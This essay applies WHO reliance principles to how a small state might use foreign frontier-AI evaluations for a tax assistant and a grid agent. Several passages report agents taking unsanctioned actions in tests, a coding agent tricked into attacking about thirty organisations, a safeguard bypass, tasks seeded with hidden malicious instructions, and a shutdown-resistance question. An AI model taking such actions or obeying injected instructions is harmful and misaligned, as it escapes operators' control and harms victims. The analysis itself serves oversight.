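# Applying the WHO Good Reliance Practices to Foreign Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

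## The WHO guidance and the evaluations that AI institutes produce

In regulatory reliance, an authority in one country gives significant weight to another authority's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Medicines regulators have done this for decades. The main international text on the practice is a set of principles from the World Health Organization (WHO), *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021).

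Governments now face a comparable problem with frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A fairly small number of public institutes and private organisations test these models. Most governments cannot repeat the tests but must still decide whether their own offices and utilities may use them. A state that uses a foreign evaluation in such a decision is a relying state. The foreign body that produced the evaluation is its reference institute, the counterpart of WHO's "reference regulatory authority".

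A hypothetical state has six technical officials. Its tax office wants to use a frontier model as a drafting assistant. Its electricity grid operator wants to give the same model access to its network and use it as an agent, a system that carries out tasks through software by itself. The officials have one foreign report, which covers version A of the model. The testers worked in English and, in 60 runs, did not see the model take any action it lacked permission to take. The supplier now sells version B. The officials must decide how much to rely on the report for each use.

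### Why medicines regulators use each other's work

The case for reliance starts with duplicated work. A manufacturer sells the same medicine in many countries, and the laboratory and clinical data behind it are largely the same everywhere. If each national regulator examines those data from the beginning, it mostly repeats what colleagues abroad have already done. In its final guidance, WHO (2021) argues that regulators should draw on others' work where they can and spend their own effort on tasks that no foreign authority can do for them, such as monitoring side effects in the local population, surveying the local market and overseeing local factories and distributors.

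Speed is a second reason. Under one WHO procedure, mainly for low- and middle-income countries, national regulators receive unredacted reports on products that WHO or a well-established regulator has already assessed, if the manufacturer consents. WHO expects the national regulators to reach their own decision within 90 calendar days.

WHO calls a decision to regulate through reliance "the hallmark of a modern and efficient regulatory authority" and rejects the worry that it means handing the job to somebody else. A 2019 WHO survey gives the claim some support. It found the practice widespread, especially among well-resourced regulators, who could do more of the work themselves if they wished. Before reliance saves any work, a regulator has to change procedures, train staff and spend time learning how the foreign authority works.

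### From the 1969 scheme to Annex 10

WHO traces the practice back to 1969, when it introduced a certification scheme for medicines in international trade. A certifying authority vouches for a product, and the importing country's authority can use the certificate in place of some or all of its own review. Benin, Bolivia and Cameroon, among others, have used the certificates this way. In 1995 the European Union introduced a procedure for member states to recognise each other's marketing authorisations, the licences to sell a medicine. Factory inspectors from many countries have also shared their results for years.

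General principles came much later. The Pan American Health Organization and the regulators' network of the Americas prepared a concept note on reliance for a conference in San Salvador in October 2018. Participants at a WHO consultation in September 2019 chose that note as the basis for a global document. WHO staff drafted the text in early 2020, consulted selected stakeholders on it in April and May, and held two rounds of public consultation between June and September.

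Many of the difficulties with AI resemble concerns that respondents raised in those rounds. Respondents wanted more emphasis on "sameness of product", the condition that the product on sale is essentially the one the foreign authority assessed. They also wanted procedures to leave enough time for local assessment, and stronger protection of local competence, which a regulator could lose by relying too readily on others.

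A WHO expert committee on pharmaceutical standards adopted the guidance in October 2020. Its members had discussed "reliance on reliance", where one authority relies on a decision that was based on someone else's assessment, and asked for a fuller explanation. The final text recommends going back to the original assessment but allows exceptions. WHO published the guidance in 2021 as Annex 10 of the committee's report (Technical Report Series, No. 1033). It is guidance for member states and creates no treaty obligation.

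Medical device regulators have since built on the WHO guidance. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum cites it in a reliance playbook of February 2026, and argues that devices vary greatly, develop quickly, and must be checked with increasingly tight resources (IMDRF, 2026). These reasons for reliance would apply equally well to AI.

### Reliance and recognition

WHO defines reliance as the act by which a regulator "takes into account and gives significant weight to assessments performed by another regulatory authority" in reaching its own decision. The definition also covers assessments by a "trusted institution" and "any other authoritative information". However heavily an authority draws on others' work, WHO's definition requires it to make its own decisions and answer for them.

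Recognition is "acceptance of the regulatory decision of another regulator or trusted institution". An authority that recognises a foreign decision makes no further assessment of its own. WHO treats recognition as a special and more formal kind of reliance, which usually needs binding legal provisions. Recognition should also be based on evidence that meeting the foreign authority's requirements is enough to meet the domestic ones.

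Under the WHO definitions, an authority can rely on the data, analysis and reviewer's reasoning in a foreign assessment, but recognition requires a foreign decision that the authority can accept.

Either practice can be unilateral or mutual, and WHO gives examples of all four combinations. A country acting unilaterally uses foreign work without asking for anything in return. Mutual arrangements often rest on agreements between governments, which are slow to set up because each side has to examine the other's regulatory system and the two must usually show that their systems are equivalent.

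| | Unilateral | Mutual |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Singapore gives a shortened evaluation to medical devices that Australia, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States has authorised through specific pathways | Regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom share assessment work through the ACCESS Consortium |
| Recognition | Mexico recognises marketing authorisations from certain foreign regulators | European Union member states recognise each other's marketing authorisations |

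A state with six technical officials and no testing institute has little to offer in a mutual arrangement between evaluators. Its realistic starting point is unilateral reliance, which requires no agreement from anyone abroad, at least as long as the evaluation report is public.

### The six principles

Annex 10 contains six principles of good reliance practice.

- Universality: any authority may use reliance, whatever its maturity or resources.
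- Sovereignty of decision-making: the national authority decides whether and how to rely on others, and it answers for the result.
- Transparency: the authority discloses whom it relies on, for what reasons and by what process.
- Respect of national and regional legal bases: reliance has to fit the law and policy of the country or region.
- Consistency: the authority defines the categories of products and processes to which reliance applies, and treats like cases alike.
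- Competence: the relying authority and the authority it relies on both need the expertise for their part of the work, and both have to maintain it.

Risk is not one of the six reliance principles. WHO covers it elsewhere in the annex, under "key concepts", advising each regulator to set its own risk-based strategy and describing four degrees of reliance that require progressively more local work. The companion text on good regulatory practices in general, Annex 11 of the same volume, has nine principles: legality, consistency, independence, impartiality, proportionality (matching regulatory effort to risk), flexibility, clarity, efficiency and transparency. WHO intends the six reliance principles to complement and extend these nine.

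An official who applied only the six principles would have no basis for distinguishing the tax office's drafting assistant from the grid operator's agent. To do that, the official needs the key concept in Annex 10 or the principle in Annex 11.

### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation of a frontier model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour, such as refusals, filters and monitoring. The most detailed shared account of how to run these tests is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice document from an international network of government institutes. It is written for third-party evaluators, who work outside the company that built the model.

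Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they start, for instance to compare several models or to judge whether one model could help a criminal break into computer systems. They then define exactly what they want to measure. NAAIMES gives the example of a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They next choose a test, often a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. They have to check that the benchmark measures the ability in question and that it is neither so easy nor so hard that different models score about the same. They also have to consider whether the questions were in the model's training data, since this can inflate its score.

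After that, the evaluators fix a protocol that sets which items to include, how to word the prompts, how many trials to run and how to score the answers. A large part of the remaining effort goes into elicitation, the attempt to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and training. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. NAAIMES warns that evaluations without effective elicitation can be badly wrong about what a model can do. Finally, the evaluators run the tests, record the results and look for faults in their set-up.

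Several kinds of test go by the name of evaluation, and they support different conclusions:

- Automated evaluations put many questions or tasks to a model and, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains, score each item without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the grading.
- Safeguard tests, or red-teaming, consist of deliberate attempts to get past a model's protections.
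- Agentic evaluations give the model tools and a longer task to carry out.
- Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it is able to.
- Human uplift studies compare what people achieve with the model and without it, for example with an ordinary internet search.

The NAAIMES document covers only the first kind in depth. The 60 runs in the invented state's report belong mostly to the third and fourth, because the testers were watching how an agent behaved while it worked. So the part of the report that matters most to the grid operator is largely outside the institutes' first common guidance. The institutes know about this gap, and the UK's AI Security Institute announces further guidance, with particular attention to agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

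A model is the trained component, while a system is the application around it, with its instructions, filters, tools and user interface. The tax office and the grid operator would use two different systems built on one model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that much evaluation research has focused on models, although people use AI through systems.

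### Who makes evaluations

Government institutes are the closest counterpart to foreign medicines regulators. The UK institute is one of the most active. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, credits it with evaluating more than 30 frontier models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both institutes serve national purposes. NIST (2026), for example, states that CAISI will advocate for US interests in international discussions on evaluation.

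Other states would want to use the AI institutes' work partly because evaluations are expensive and their own budgets are smaller. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026), a policy paper on developing economies from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, puts the 2025 allocations at $82 million for the United States' institute, $65 million for the United Kingdom's, $51 million for the European Union's and $36.5 million for Canada's. Initial allocations for comparable work were about $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India. One large academic comparison of 30 models cost about $38,000 in access fees for the closed models alone, and the open models took an estimated 19,500 hours of computing on specialised processors.

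Ten governments and regional bodies cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The members are the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, with the United Kingdom becoming coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement.

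So far, the Network has mainly produced shared methods and some joint testing exercises. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists points on which members agree, including that evaluators should state their objectives and that non-specialists should be able to follow the headline findings. Members also agree on the need to test whole systems as well as models, but have not settled how. Kenya is the only developing country in the Network, as Partnership on AI points out, so most states that might rely on its members' evaluations do not belong to it.

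Independent organisations test frontier models too. *AI Model Registries* (2024) names METR and Apollo as research groups that were developing evaluations and sharing the results. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking every frontier company to place outside evaluators inside the firm. The signatories want to bar companies from owning those evaluators or tying payment to the findings.

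Developers also test their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessment as a complement to this internal work. A relying state may therefore have several reports on one model, from authors with different interests in the result.

### Findings without a licensing decision

An evaluation produces findings such as scores, success rates, weaknesses in the safeguards and descriptions of behaviour. It usually does not include a verdict that the model is safe enough for a given use. According to CEPA, when the UK institute tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, it found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were closed before release. The findings led to these fixes but did not amount to a licence for the model.

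The law in most places also does not say what evaluation result would count as a pass. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts thirty provisions that make evaluation the duty of a national authority, and twenty-three that create institutes, test programmes or similar structures without imposing a mechanism on anyone. The jurisdictions largely agree that there should be tests, but they have no common standard for passing them. NAAIMES places the interpretation of results outside the scope of its technical guidance.

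Neither document surveys what institutes write in their reports, and some reports may well come closer to a judgement than these two suggest. Still, a tester would have good reason to withhold one. *AI Model Registries* said in 2024 that evaluations at the time could not guarantee safety, and an institute that does not know where a foreign buyer will install a model is poorly placed to declare it fit for that use.

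The main difference from medicines is that a medicines regulator assesses a product because a company has applied for permission to sell it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties the amount of testing to the product's risk and novelty and approves the developer's test protocols. The regulator then weighs benefit against risk for a stated use and approves or rejects the product. A regulator abroad can read both the assessment and the decision it led to.

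Recognition, in WHO's sense, means accepting a regulatory decision. If a foreign institute has made no such decision, the relying state has nothing to recognise, and a government that announced it would "recognise" the institute's report would in practice be inventing the decision. Reliance is still possible, because WHO's definition of it extends to assessments by trusted institutions. WHO's definition of a reference authority also includes bodies whose "regulatory work products", as well as decisions, others use. An AI institute can reasonably fit that description even if it regulates nobody.

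The second is that the relying state has to supply the standard of acceptability. Even if the 60 runs were independent and resembled real use, seeing no unsanctioned actions would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of almost 5 per cent per run, because (1 − 0.049)^60 is about 0.05. A tax official who reads every draft before it leaves the office might accept a rate like that, but a grid operator whose agent runs many times a day could not. The finding is the same in both cases, so the six officials have to decide what rate is acceptable for each use.

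Regulators also license medicines for particular conditions, while a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The AI Now Institute's *What Can We Learn from the FDA Model for AI Regulation* concludes that FDA-style control carries over most directly to finished applications. It describes a possibly intractable problem at the level of the underlying model, because nobody can list in advance all the harms to test for. On this view, the relying state is well placed to do part of the assessment, because it knows which two applications it has to decide on and the reference institute probably did not.

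The difference could narrow if states adopted approval regulation for frontier AI. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out such a scheme, in which regulators would build up a private stock of tests to check what companies report. An evaluation would then lead to an official decision, which other states could consider recognising.

### Earlier proposals for sharing evaluations between states

Several proposals would have states share the work of testing AI. The closest to reliance in medicines regulation is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would set standards, monitor whether companies and states comply, and spread access to the technology. It would grow out of the network of AI institutes. Members would exchange data and results, and might specialise,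 one in interpretability research and another in biological risk, so that none has to spread its resources across every area. Companies would also avoid repeated tests that yield the same evidence.

This is WHO's argument about duplication in medicines, but here it leads to a different arrangement. Belfield's agency would focus mainly on the places where companies train frontier models, and states that stayed outside the regime could lose access to advanced chips. A country that trains no frontier models and only wants to know whether its grid operator may buy one would benefit from the shared test results but have little use for the inspections. Belfield also discusses a rival plan, by Trager and colleagues (2023), for an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, as is done in civil aviation. That plan also concerns how well states regulate developers, and it does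 not address how a buyer abroad should interpret a report on one model.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is an index that scores states partly on mutual recognition of certification across borders. One of its indicators is whether a country's accreditation body has signed either of two global arrangements under which such bodies accept each other's work. These arrangements are useful if certificates for AI products become common, but they do not help with a report that does not certify anything.

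Partnership on AI advises developing countries, the states most likely to need reliance, to decide what needs checking, learn the methods, build capacity, set requirements and cooperate with partners abroad. Cooperation means training, shared tools, and pooled data and computing power. Most of this advice concerns local work rather than reliance. The paper stresses local work because most tests are in English and reflect Western settings, so they can miss harms that appear elsewhere. This is a strong reason, and it limits any reliance scheme. But building capacity takes years, and the tax office and the grid operator want an answer sooner.

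Searches found no published proposal to apply medicines regulators' reliance practices to evaluations of AI models. Applying the WHO principles to the invented state's two decisions is therefore this reference's own analysis, and neither WHO nor the Network has endorsed it.

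## Which decisions the state makes and keeps

The six officials should begin by writing down the decisions that the foreign report will inform, such as whether to sign the tax office's purchase order and whether to allow a new connection to the grid operator's network. "Is this model safe?" is too broad, because nobody in their government has to answer it.

The tax office is part of the government, so its decision is whether to buy access to version B for a year. Staff would use it to draft letters to taxpayers, and an official would read every draft before it went out. Suppose the grid operator is a private company licensed by the energy ministry. The company wants the agent to read equipment data, diagnose faults and change settings without an engineer approving each step. Under the licence, the ministry can forbid this, allow it or attach conditions.

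Once the decisions are written this way, the officials can see which parts of the report bear on each. The 60 runs are of little use to the tax office because the drafting assistant takes almost no actions of its own. The office needs to know how often the drafts contain errors and whether confidential data could leak, and the report may cover neither. The 60 runs are the most relevant finding for the grid operator, since agents do sometimes exceed their instructions. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in July 2026, agents took nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

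### What a state without a frontier developer can decide

The invented state cannot decide whether a company abroad trains a model, releases it, replaces one version with another or withdraws it. It cannot license or tax that company, but it can regulate the people and organisations that use the model on its territory. These include deployers, the organisations that use a model in a service or process.

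| Decision | Whom it reaches | Example in the invented state |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | Companies that sell to the government | The tax office refuses to buy until the supplier provides test results for version B |
| Use in critical infrastructure | Operators of power, water and communications networks | The energy ministry forbids the agent to change settings on the grid |
| Conditions on deployers | Any organisation that uses the model under a licence or contract | The grid operator must log the agent's actions and be able to stop it |
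| Public warnings | Everyone in the country | The government warns that criminals are using the model to forge tax letters |
| Emergency preparation | Public services and infrastructure operators | The grid control room practises working without the agent |

Warnings and emergency preparation matter even for models that nobody in the government wants to buy.

The analyst Anton Leicht argues that states without a frontier developer should focus on how models are used, because their domestic laws never had more than a marginal effect on frontier development. The mapping finds that such states have largely done so already. Most of their rules concern procurement, public administration, online platforms and financial institutions.

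### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

The mapping, a working paper of August 2026, covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them Japan, Brazil, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its researchers looked for rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, and recorded an absence where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. By 30 July 2026 the researchers had 382 provisions from 101 documents, and 205 confirmed absences.

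Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The European Union and Brazil account for more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are binding, and four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation.

The paper is inconsistent about which jurisdictions impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Its abstract reports none outside the European Union, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty, alongside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The safest reading is that the European Union has such a duty, South Korea may have one, and the other jurisdictions in the sample do not.

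Eleven of the jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Elsewhere, an institute that finds a serious flaw has to persuade the developer or another part of government to act. The invented state should therefore not assume that its reference institute had the power to get a problem fixed.

These numbers describe texts, not practice. The researchers chose the sample deliberately, so it does not represent all countries, and they left out defence and national security. They also made one record for each section of a document, so a high count reflects detailed drafting more than strong obligations. Most of the twenty are larger or richer than a state with six technical officials, and such a state probably has less AI law.

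The state may not need much new legislation. The mapping found that financial supervisors often get results without it. None of the five financial-sector documents in the sample is a statute, but 15 of their 21 provisions are recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. A bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. The energy ministry in the invented state has similar power over the grid operator.

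Older reporting rules also have triggers that were written before AI agents. If the operator must report only power cuts, it would not have to report an agent that changed a setting without permission but caused no cut. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority addressed a similar gap by listing generative AI and deepfakes among the grounds for reporting a suspicion. The energy ministry could likewise add unauthorized actions by an agent to the list of reportable events.

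### Procurement as a point of decision

A state with little AI law can still require suppliers to answer questions when it buys their systems, as Japan does. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 works through guidance, information requests and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies. The government's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI is more demanding. Agencies use check sheets with requirements for testing and conformity assessment, and they verify a system before release and again after a major model update.

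These requirements apply only to companies that sell to the government, and they create no legally enforceable duty. An expert on Japan consulted for the mapping said that those who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". People in other countries may not treat guidance as an order, but a buyer anywhere can write the same requirements into a contract.

The tax office could copy the Japanese approach almost unchanged. A clause requiring verification after major updates would oblige the supplier to account for the move from version A to version B. But the office has much less bargaining power than the Japanese government, and a supplier may choose to lose a small contract rather than run new tests for it. The office could more realistically ask for evidence already prepared for larger buyers. Governments would also have more influence if several of them asked for the same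 evidence.

Leicht distinguishes conditions on the evidence a supplier must produce from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. No document in the twenty-jurisdiction sample contains the second kind, which would be of no use to the invented state because it has no domestic supplier.

### Three tests of sovereignty

Under WHO's principle of sovereignty, reliance "does not imply dependence", and a regulator that practises it is not "out-sourcing" its authority or responsibility. Any government could claim to respect this principle, but officials can check the claim more easily by asking whether the state can reach a different conclusion from the foreign institute, give its own reasons and act on them.

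A government would lose the ability to disagree if it ruled that any model tested by a certain institute was fit for public use or, less visibly, if the tax office signed the contract before asking for the technical opinion. The six officials can protect themselves by recording, before they study the findings, what result would lead them to refuse. Disagreement can go in either direction. The ministry might forbid the agent despite 60 clean runs, because one rare failure could black out a city. The tax office might buy a model with an unfavourable report if the fault lay in abilities that a drafting assistant without tools could not use.

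The state has to explain how the foreign finding applies to the local use. "The institute saw no unsanctioned action" describes the result of a test. To justify allowing the agent, the state would also have to explain why the test resembled the electricity grid closely enough, what the agent could damage and who would notice. A minister explaining a blackout to parliament could hardly rely on a foreign institute's having been satisfied, especially if that institute had never considered an electricity grid.

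Acting on a conclusion takes both legal power and practical means. The six officials could easily end up like most of the evaluation bodies in the mapping, able to analyse a model but unable to act on their findings. Their file should name the person who signs each decision and confirm that this person can suspend the use later. It should also show that suspension would work. New South Wales, in Australia, requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that includes the question of whether a system can be shut down without resistance. The energy ministry would need an answer to that question before it allowed the connection.

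### Legal authority to rely

WHO wants reliance to have a clear mandate, but many laws do not mention it. WHO then allows an authority to adopt reliance by interpreting existing rules, as long as the legal framework does not explicitly prohibit it. A change of policy can be enough if it is broadly consistent with the legislation. If the law prohibits reliance, WHO advises governments to consider revising the law within a reasonable time.

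The tax office can easily apply this. If procurement law lets a buyer consider technical evidence about a product, a foreign test report can count as such evidence, and a short internal policy would make the practice official. WHO also wants senior management to endorse a reliance strategy so that staff know what they may do. For six officials, a page signed by the responsible minister might be enough.

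The grid case shows that the WHO principle needs an addition when officials apply it to AI. A medicines law already gives the regulator power to refuse a product, so officials only have to interpret which evidence the regulator may use. AI officials may not have that power. If the operator's licence gave the ministry no say over software, a generous reading of the law on evidence would not help, and the government would need a new licence condition or a statute. Officials should therefore establish that somebody has the power to decide before they consider whether that person may rely on a foreign report.

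WHO also says governments should adopt rules on reliance to gain efficiency and capacity, not to cut the regulator's resources. If an energy ministry dismissed its six officials because it had the foreign report, it would soon have no one who could assess the next one.

### Reliance by rich states

Some authorities use reliance because they have the expertise but too few people, and others because they want knowledge they lack at home. Under WHO's principle of universality, using reliance does not imply that an authority is poor.

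The wealthiest AI institutes already share work. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the results. WHO counts such joint work as mutual reliance. According to the mapping, the European AI Office has a contract with the research group METR for help with its methods for assessing loss of control.

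So the invented state need not be embarrassed to rely on a foreign report, but it is in a weaker position than these institutes. The British and American teams could check each other's contributions, while the state's six officials mostly have to judge a finished product. According to the mapping, the better-resourced body in an unequal partnership also tends to set the agenda and the methods. Universality gives every state good reason to rely on others, even though some states are less able to notice a mistake.

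### The withdrawal of American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, requiring it to have a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

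A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (Xinhua, 2026).

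A state could have followed every WHO principle in approving one of these models for its grid and still lost access the same evening. It can always refuse a model, but it can use one only for as long as the supplier's government permits. When the supply of medicines fails, pharmacies and hospitals can draw on their stocks, but customers who reach a model over the internet have no copy to use. When access to these models ended, customers usually had no contractual remedy, and businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks.

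Such a withdrawal would be a nuisance for the tax office, because staff would go back to writing letters themselves. But an agent that stopped halfway through a series of changes to the grid could leave equipment in a condition no engineer had chosen. The ministry should therefore allow the agent only if engineers can take over at any point, and it should require the operator to practise these takeovers.

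The state would also have lacked information. Press reports suggested that the order followed the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards, which would let users access the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. An operator with one of these models on its network would have wanted to know about the discovery at once. But the US government published no criteria for its action, so other states could not judge whether its reason applied to them. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process to evaluate the security risks of frontier models, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem.

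Commentators disagree about the motive for the order. Woodward and Rogoyski treat it as proof that access is a privilege the producing state can withdraw regardless of alliances. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the order may have reflected a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, or a misguided response to one, and that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The motive affects how likely another such order is and whether diplomacy could prevent it, but the grid operator needs the same emergency plan whatever the motive, because the agent would stop either way.

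A state that switched to a Chinese supplier could still lose access, because China could restrict future models from its own companies. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining measures such as negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a reserve. They think most states can control where a model runs, what data it receives and how organisations use it, but cannot train frontier models as fast as the leaders.

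If the state wants an AI reserve for the grid, officials need a report on the reserve model before an emergency, because the foreign report covers version A of the original model and is not evidence about a replacement from another company. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, for example, the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. Engineers who can run the network without an agent are probably the better reserve.

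### Models that arrive without approval

Faster access is a main aim of the WHO guidance, because a new medicine normally stays off the market until the regulator approves it. An AI model, however, may be available in a browser on the day of its release, so critics can fairly ask what reliance would speed up.

Delay causes a different harm here, because tax staff may paste letters into the public version of the model from their personal accounts while officials deliberate. A prompt decision, even a refusal with an explanation, would replace this unsupervised use with a rule that managers can enforce. Speed therefore matters more for protection than for access. The contract and the licence also provide points of control for the two decisions in the example, so the model does not enter the tax office's systems or the grid's control network without somebody's consent.

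WHO also recommends reliance beyond the first approval, for instance when authorities monitor safety, inspect factories or assess changes to a product already on sale. An official who oversees AI can use a foreign report on a new fault in the same way, even without a licensing system. The objection still holds for private use. A foreign evaluation may help the government warn citizens about a model they use at home, but it gives the government no new power to stop them from using it.

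### Harm that crosses borders

Refusing a model protects the grid from the operator's own agent, but not from an attacker's. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The victims' governments could not have prevented this by declining to buy the model.

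An evaluation can inform defence as well as purchasing. In the July 2026 assessment, the strongest closed models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six or seven of ten attempts. The attack would have taken a human expert about twenty hours. A grid operator that does not plan to use AI still has reason to read such a result. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services. The energy ministry can order the operator to fix these without asking any foreign government or company.

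This reply has limits, because a state can prepare hospitals for a biological attack but cannot by itself stop a model abroad from helping someone make the weapon. That would take action by the developer or its host government. The WHO principles are of little help here because they cover how an authority uses other people's assessments, not how states restrain a producer.

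## What the relying state must be able to do itself

An authority can use other people's assessments only if its own staff can understand them and, when necessary, disagree with them. WHO's principle of competence also applies to the foreign institute, but the relying state has the most control over its own competence.

WHO expects the relying authority to have senior staff and experts who can make good use of foreign information in the local context. It also expects them to stay expert in the work the authority does without relying on others, such as monitoring side effects at home. Reliance should help build these skills, for instance through staff exchanges. Under two medicines procedures, one European and one Swiss, experts from relying countries can observe and take part in the assessment.

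### A minimum list for AI

Annex 10 does not list the skills in detail. For AI, its two duties translate into at least five abilities:

- reading a foreign evaluation critically
- questioning its authors
- running a small confirmatory test through the access that any customer can buy
- following incidents at home
- advising a minister against the foreign finding when local facts require it

Critical reading starts with the decisions and grounds for refusal that the officials have already written down. AISI reports that the French institute gives similar advice to evaluators with few resources. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) uses the example of a rail company considering an AI recruitment tool to show how an organisation can work out what it needs to know about a tool. Staff wonder whether the tool saves them time or creates rework, and the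 evaluators turn that worry into a measure of productivity. The tax office could do the same with its letters.

The officials then have to find out what the numbers in the report count. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by members of the Network in which this was far from obvious. Some harmless tasks contained a hidden malicious instruction, and an agent that refused the whole task was marked as failing, although it had done no harm. Human annotators used a separate category for runs they couldn't judge because of a technical failure. The agents' tools were also simulated.

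An official who knew this would ask how many of the 60 runs in the foreign report ended in a technical failure. If 20 did, only 40 runs would be informative, and the highest rate of unsanctioned actions compatible with the result would rise from about 5 to about 7 per cent of runs. The official would also ask whether the tools were real and who read the records of the agent's actions.

The reference institute might not answer the relying state's questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian institute, advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and use their results responsibly, but accepts that they should withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on cyberattacks. The relying state's officials need enough technical knowledge to tell a reasonable refusal from a gap in the evaluation.

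For the confirmatory test, the tax office could give version B a hundred old cases with the names removed and have experienced staff mark the errors in its drafts. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 per cent. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a sample, but people can score all the letters when there are only a hundred. For larger tests, it points to Inspect and Moonshot, two programs that come with many public benchmarks installed. It leaves open whether cheaper, reduced versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

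The grid operator can learn much less from a small test. Twenty runs would almost certainly reveal a fault that occurs in one run in five, but would miss one that occurs in one run in a hundred about 82 per cent of the time. The test could therefore show that version B is much worse than version A, but not that version B is safe on a grid.

The state can rely on others least for tracking incidents. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) gives the example of a regulator with few resources for monitoring devices after approval. It learns from a foreign regulator which devices have been withdrawn for safety reasons, then decides whether local conditions justify doing the same. A foreign AI institute could likewise pass on news of a fault in version B, but nobody abroad would notice if the tax office's letters were giving taxpayers the wrong deadline.

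Advising against a foreign finding requires seniority as well as skill. The adviser has to explain to a minister that "no unsanctioned action in 60 runs" could still mean about one such action a day if the agent runs twenty times a day. A supplier and a grid operator may be telling the minister the opposite. IMDRF advises regulators to keep the freedom to change or end a reliance programme, but they can use it only if someone on the staff is prepared to recommend doing so.

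### How six officials could divide the work

Suppose the unit has six people. A statistician and a machine-learning engineer read each report, write to its authors and run the confirmatory tests. A security specialist collects incidents. An engineer on loan from the energy ministry judges whether a test resembles the grid and what the agent could damage there. An expert in government IT purchasing works with the tax office on its cases and its contract. The head of the unit advises the minister. Each of the six also needs a deputy among the others, because a single resignation could otherwise leave the unit without a necessary skill.

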